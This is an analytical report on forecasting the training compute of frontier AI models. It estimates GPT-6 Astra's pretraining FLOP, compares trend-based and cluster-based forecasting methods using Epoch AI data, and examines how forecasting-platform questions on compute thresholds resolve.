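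The site, chip type and approximate chip count are therefore officially confirmed, but these reports include neither a training time nor a total in FLOP. A Grace Blackwell GPU has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If OpenAI used 100,000 of them for 60 to 120 days at 30–50% utilization, pretraining took between 3.9 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26, falls within that range, so it is unclear which run was larger. Training with 8-bit numbers could double Astra's figure, and the chip count, given only as "more than 100,000", has no stated upper limit.

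Epoch AI does not appear to have published a training compute estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP contains none. A September 2026 copy of its summary of key findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although other parts of that summary were out of date. The ten most recent items on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, through December 3, 2026, cover chip shipments and Anthropic's spending on compute but include no such estimate. An individual database entry could still contain one.

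The published trend has not changed during this gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020 for language models in the top five by training compute. The summary gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The regression can use only models with compute estimates, and neither page describes an adjustment for models without them.

The dashboard also puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000 times. Growth of 5 times a year would take 5.7 years to reach that total, which suggests that the data behind the line end in late 2025 or early 2026. If growth had continued at that rate from January 2020 to November 2026, the total would be roughly 60,000 times. The figures are rounded too coarsely to settle the date, but the rate probably describes growth up to about Grok 4, not growth in 2026.

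Including an estimate for Astra could change the measured trend in compute per model. If the largest training runs grew 5 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, they would reach 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP by Astra's release in September 2026. That is above the whole range calculated here for Astra's pretraining, even if the range is doubled to account for the use of 8-bit numbers. The largest runs may have started to grow more slowly, or OpenAI may have trained Astra for longer or on many more chips than assumed. Another developer may also have completed a larger run without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its compute.

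## Effects on forecasts of training compute

Some forecasters predict the compute of future training runs by extending the trend of past ones. Others start with the clusters that companies plan to build and work out how large a run those clusters could support. A forecast from past runs needs only their dates and compute estimates. A forecast from planned hardware also needs a way to convert the capacity of a cluster into the compute of one run:

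**training compute = cluster's peak FLOP/s × share used × utilization × seconds of training**

A forecast based on a planned cluster uses the compute identity with one extra factor, the share of the cluster the developer uses for the run. Owners often announce the size of a planned cluster but rarely say how much of it a single run will occupy. The best evidence is the share developers used in past runs, which analysts can calculate only for runs whose cluster and number of chips are known.

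### How large the biggest clusters may become

Pilz and colleagues projected the leading cluster of June 2030 from growth between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trend lines to 57 clusters that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Applying the resulting growth rates to Colossus, the leader in March 2025, roughly reproduces their projections:

| Quantity | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | Projection for June 2030 |
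|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2.5× | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6× | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9× | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0× | 9 GW |

The 90% interval for annual growth in speed is narrow, at 2.4 to 2.7 times, but over five years it compounds to a difference of almost a factor of two. The interval also assumes that the trend continues. Pilz and colleagues think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money, but 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial facility uses. They expect developers may respond by dividing runs among several sites. If so, the size of the leading cluster would no longer limit the largest run.

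In June 2026, Epoch AI published a faster trend, in which the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. It fitted a line to ten record-setting capacities from its newer database. The database covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, but Epoch AI had looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few that would have set a record.

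The line is fitted to only ten points, all estimates, so Epoch AI refitted it 1,000 times, each time randomly changing the capacities and dates by plausible amounts. Most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, which means doubling every five to ten months.

Epoch AI also expected a pause, projecting that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and that no site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It projected that Meta's Hyperion would become the largest site at the start of 2028, with 3.7 million. That figure falls between the two trends. The seven-month trend line would have reached about 5.3 million by that date, and Colossus growing at Pilz and colleagues' rate from March 2025 would have reached about 2.7 million.

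### From a site to a run

In December 2025, Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so three months of the whole site would provide:

**3 × 23 × 2 × 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP**

A developer that used a tenth of the site for the same three months would get 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, whereas using the whole site would give nearly three times that estimate. A forecaster who knew everything about the site except what share the developer would use could not tell whether the next model trained there would set a record for training compute.

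The other quantities in the conversion are uncertain too, but they vary much less:

| Unknown | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site used | 10–100% | 10 |
| Length of the run | 60–120 days | 2 |
| Capacity of the site | 285,000–480,000 H100-equivalents | 1.7 |
| Utilization | 30–50% | 1.7 |

The capacity range comes from Epoch AI's judgment that its estimates for record-setting sites are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time. Its central estimate for Atlanta is about 370,000. An exact chip count for the site would reduce the uncertainty by a factor of 1.7, while knowing the share would reduce it by a factor of 10.

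Lee's figure of 23 runs a month appears to assume high utilization. To reach it with 370,000 H100-equivalents, the site would need to achieve about 50% of its peak 16-bit throughput. At 30%, it could do about 14 runs a month.

The capacity of an unfinished site is much harder to know. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. That would take about 3.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure scales as Atlanta's does. Epoch AI's table, from six months after Lee's forecast, lists 890,000 for Wisconsin in February 2027 and no expansion after that. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about a planned site's capacity by a factor of four, before considering the share.

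### What past links say about the share

The range of 10–100% is deliberately wide. Three well-documented runs suggest that developers use much more than 10% of a cluster for their largest models.

| Run | Chips used | Capacity of the cluster or site | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 24,576 H100s | Two-thirds |
| Grok-3 | 100,000 H100s, by one report | 100,000 to 200,000 | Half to all |
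| GPT-6 Astra | More than 100,000 Grace Blackwells | 250,000 to 510,000 H100-equivalents | About half to all |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one GB200, a Grace Blackwell GPU, as 2.53 H100s, so 100,000 GB200s equal about 253,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100-equivalents from December 2025 and about 510,000 from late May 2026. OpenAI would have needed roughly the whole site to train Astra in early 2026, but only about half of it in the summer.

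If a developer used between half and all of Fairwater Atlanta for three months, the run would use between 7 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Evidence from only three runs would reduce the uncertainty about the share of a cluster used for a run from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2. The industry-wide ratio of ten to one between clusters and runs cannot replace this evidence because it does not account for ownership.

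These three runs are probably not typical. All are very large, and a company has more reason to talk about a run that fills an impressive cluster than one that uses only a small part of it. A forecaster could reasonably use the shares for a developer's biggest run of the year, but not for an ordinary release.

### Using a company's total instead

A forecaster can avoid the question of which site a developer will use by starting with all the compute the developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives estimates for five American labs at the end of 2025:

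| Lab | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is well supported. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of the power-based estimate.

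The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of its own, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on how much of the parent company's compute each lab receives. Epoch AI says its estimate of DeepMind's share involves "significant guesswork" and that the share could plausibly be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of Google's total.

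The next step is to estimate the share of the total that goes to training. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Epoch AI puts the R&D half at about 900,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models.

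If that pattern continued in 2025, final runs received less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute over the year, but a single run could still have used more than a quarter of the chips at one time. For example, if OpenAI put all 900,000 H100-equivalents into one run for three months and spent the other nine months on experiments, final runs would account for only a quarter of that year's research compute. At 40% utilization, such a run would take 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, twice what all of Fairwater Atlanta could provide in the same time by Lee's estimate.

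Astra gives some idea of how far below this ceiling a real run might fall. Its 253,000 H100-equivalents were about 28% of the chips OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025, or 15% of all its chips. Both shares were probably lower when Astra was trained, since OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026.

Company totals can partly replace links to individual clusters because they include sites that analysts have never identified, and they still apply if a developer spreads a run over several campuses. The interval for OpenAI's total also spans less than a factor of two. But analysts cannot tell from a total whether the developer could connect enough of its chips for a single run. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the largest site where Epoch AI lists it as a user, Fairwater Atlanta, had about 370,000, and OpenAI shared that site with Microsoft.

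The totals also depend on links between companies and particular sites. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chip mix relies on attributing Amazon's Indiana campus to Anthropic. That campus has 470,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about 40% of Anthropic's total. For Meta in 2024, Epoch AI relied partly on the company's statement that it would train frontier models on a new cluster of 100,000 H100s.

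### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators often care more about how many models will exceed a compute threshold than about the largest run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that 10 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in a conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, and 528 in an aggressive one.

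The projection first estimates the compute of each year's largest run by multiplying three inputs: the money invested in the cluster, the computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It then uses the historical spread of training compute to estimate how far other models will fall below the largest run, adjusts the number of models near the top, and samples the number of models expected that year. The forecast is the number of sampled models above the threshold.

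Epoch AI started its forecast from an investment of about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. It supported this figure with the estimated $4 billion cost of the first phase of Colossus, which trained Grok-3. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. Running them for 100 days at 50% of their 16-bit peak gives 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is reasonably close to the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok-3.

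This calculation assumes that the largest run uses the whole cluster. The projection allows utilization to vary from 20% to 60% and run length to grow to about nine months, but it has no separate input for the share of the cluster used. If developers used half of their clusters, each year's largest run would use half as much compute. With compute growing 4.6 times a year, as in the median scenario, runs would reach each threshold about five months later.

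A delay of that size matters for a forecast of the first model above 10^28 FLOP. It matters much less for a forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, when the largest runs should be far above that level. Epoch AI found that hardware efficiency and run length hardly affected the 2030 count, because its uncertainty about them spanned a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment. By the same reasoning, confirming which hardware trained which models would improve forecasts of this count very little.

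Models without a compute estimate are a more serious problem. Epoch AI recorded 70 notable new models for 2023 but had estimates for only 44 of them. It argues that leaving out the rest makes little difference, because the number of models with estimates has grown by 18% a year, compared with 12% for all notable models. If both trends continued to 2030, 140 of that year's 155 notable new models would have estimates.

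That argument holds only if the share of models with a compute estimate rises from 63% to 90%. But Epoch AI says in the same report that frontier developers have tended to publish fewer training details, and that the number of models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. If the share stayed at 63%, Epoch AI would have estimates for only about 97 of the 155 models. A regulator with access to developers' own figures could then find many more models above a threshold than the public database contained.

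A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), uses the same records, Epoch AI's notable models and their compute estimates, to project how many models will exceed training compute thresholds up to 2028. The two forecasts could therefore agree and still share an error caused by models missing from those records.

### When a forecast has no published answer

Forecasting platforms need a definite answer to each question, but questions about training compute may not have one. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. In December 2025, the consensus forecast was 81% for an American organisation and 55% for a non-American one, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

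The rules give priority to a developer's own statement about training compute. Without one, the organisers use Epoch AI's estimate, and if Epoch AI hasn't published an estimate, they wait. They will consult experts or other research organisations if Epoch AI stops providing estimates. The rules set no time limit on the wait if Epoch AI continues its work but never publishes a figure for the model, which is the more likely case.

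GPT-6 Astra could become such a case. OpenAI has not published a total for its training compute, and the question's threshold lies within the plausible range for Astra's pretraining, 3.9 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Identifying the exact machine that trained Astra wouldn't resolve the question without also knowing how long the run lasted and the machine's utilization.

Even a very uncertain estimate would settle the question, because the rules don't depend on Epoch AI's confidence grades. A "Speculative" figure of 1.1 × 10^27 would count as a Yes, even though the true value could be 30 times lower. The organisers would void the question if a later estimate or disclosure showed that a model released before the question opened had passed 10^27.

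When a question resolves on published figures, forecasters must predict what developers will train and whether a published figure will show it. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that an American developer will pass 10^27 FLOP in time and thinks that, if that happens, there is an 85% chance a published figure will confirm it. The forecaster should answer 81%, ignoring the small chance that the question resolves Yes by mistake. Someone who is certain that a figure will appear but only 81% sure about the training would give the same answer.

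Careful wording can reduce this difficulty, as two questions on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, show. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) asks for a quantity that a developer may never reveal. *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022) asks only for the highest estimate, which outsiders can look up. The second question is easier to resolve, but a secret run could be larger than the recorded answer.

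Relying on a government to settle a forecast also has risks. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) gave a 90% chance that the government would conclude before 2026 that a model's training had passed 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, possibly because President Trump revoked the executive order on reporting large training runs that month.

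A few forecasting questions can't be answered without linking a model to the hardware that trained it. Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model* resolved at 50,900 GPUs for 2023, almost twice the median forecast of 27,900, although only seven people had made predictions. A related page, by Barnett (2020), lists 200,000 for 2024. That figure is hard to check against xAI's Colossus, which by Epoch AI's count had about 100,000 chips in September 2024 and reached 200,000 only in February 2025. The right answer depends on which chips xAI was using for a training run on December 31, 2024.

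The prediction market Manifold has a similar question about spending, *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?*, which counts a cluster only if its computers are all "training one model". If a company built $100 billion of hardware at one site but divided it among experiments, customers and several models, the answer would still be No. Another Manifold question, *End of pre-training era for language models*, is about how a model's compute was split between pretraining and later stages. It resolves as "N/A" if the answer is still unclear after a year. RAND's question has no equivalent rule.

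### Do forecasters need the links at all?

There is a reasonable case that linking training runs to hardware doesn't affect forecasts of training compute. Training compute has grown fairly steadily for 15 years despite changes in chips, companies and methods, and a forecaster can extend that trend without knowing which cluster trained which model. Epoch AI tested this approach on its own records. It used data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were wrong by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models.

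These are decent results for a simple method, but an error of five matters more when the count is small, and Epoch AI's median forecast was only 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The test also compared the predictions with Epoch AI's database, so models whose compute nobody could estimate were missing from both the forecast and the result. Epoch AI tested only the trend, without its estimates of investment and hardware, so the test provides little evidence about converting clusters into runs.

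Astra is a more recent test, but only one case. The trend line, extended from Grok 4, overshoots the plausible range for Astra's pretraining. A forecaster working from hardware in early December 2025 could have taken the largest site then known, Fairwater Atlanta, and assumed that the run would use half to all of it, based on the shares used for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. That gives 185,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's minimum for Astra, about 253,000, falls inside that range even though OpenAI used a different site. The forecaster would have needed to know which hardware trained the earlier models, but not where Astra would be trained.

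Neither method predicts individual models well. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which neither a trend line for the largest runs nor a list of OpenAI's data centres would have shown in advance.

The two methods also give incompatible answers for 2030. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year from Grok 4, they will reach about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP by June 2030. Pilz and colleagues' projected cluster, used in full for 90 days at 40% utilization, would supply 6.2 × 10^28 FLOP, about a twentieth as much. Extending the run to nine months would raise this to 1.9 × 10^29. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined the likely limits on supply and considered a similar figure, 2 × 10^29, feasible by the end of the decade.

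Longer runs can close only part of the gap. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, training compute can grow faster than the capacity of the largest site only if developers use a larger share of the site, get more speed from each chip, or combine several sites.

How long the first option lasts depends on the share that developers use already. The table shows how many years the largest runs could keep growing 5 times a year at the largest single site before they filled it, if their length and utilization stayed the same:

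| Growth of the largest site | Runs now use half the site | Runs now use a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year (Pilz and colleagues) | 1.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 3.3× a year (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 5.5 years |

Forecasts of training compute depend on how much of the largest site a run uses, which can't be determined from the trend line alone. If runs use a tenth of the largest site, a forecaster can extend the trend to around the end of the decade at Epoch AI's growth rate. If they use shares like those of Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3 and Astra, growth should slow within two years of runs reaching their maximum length, unless developers train across several sites.
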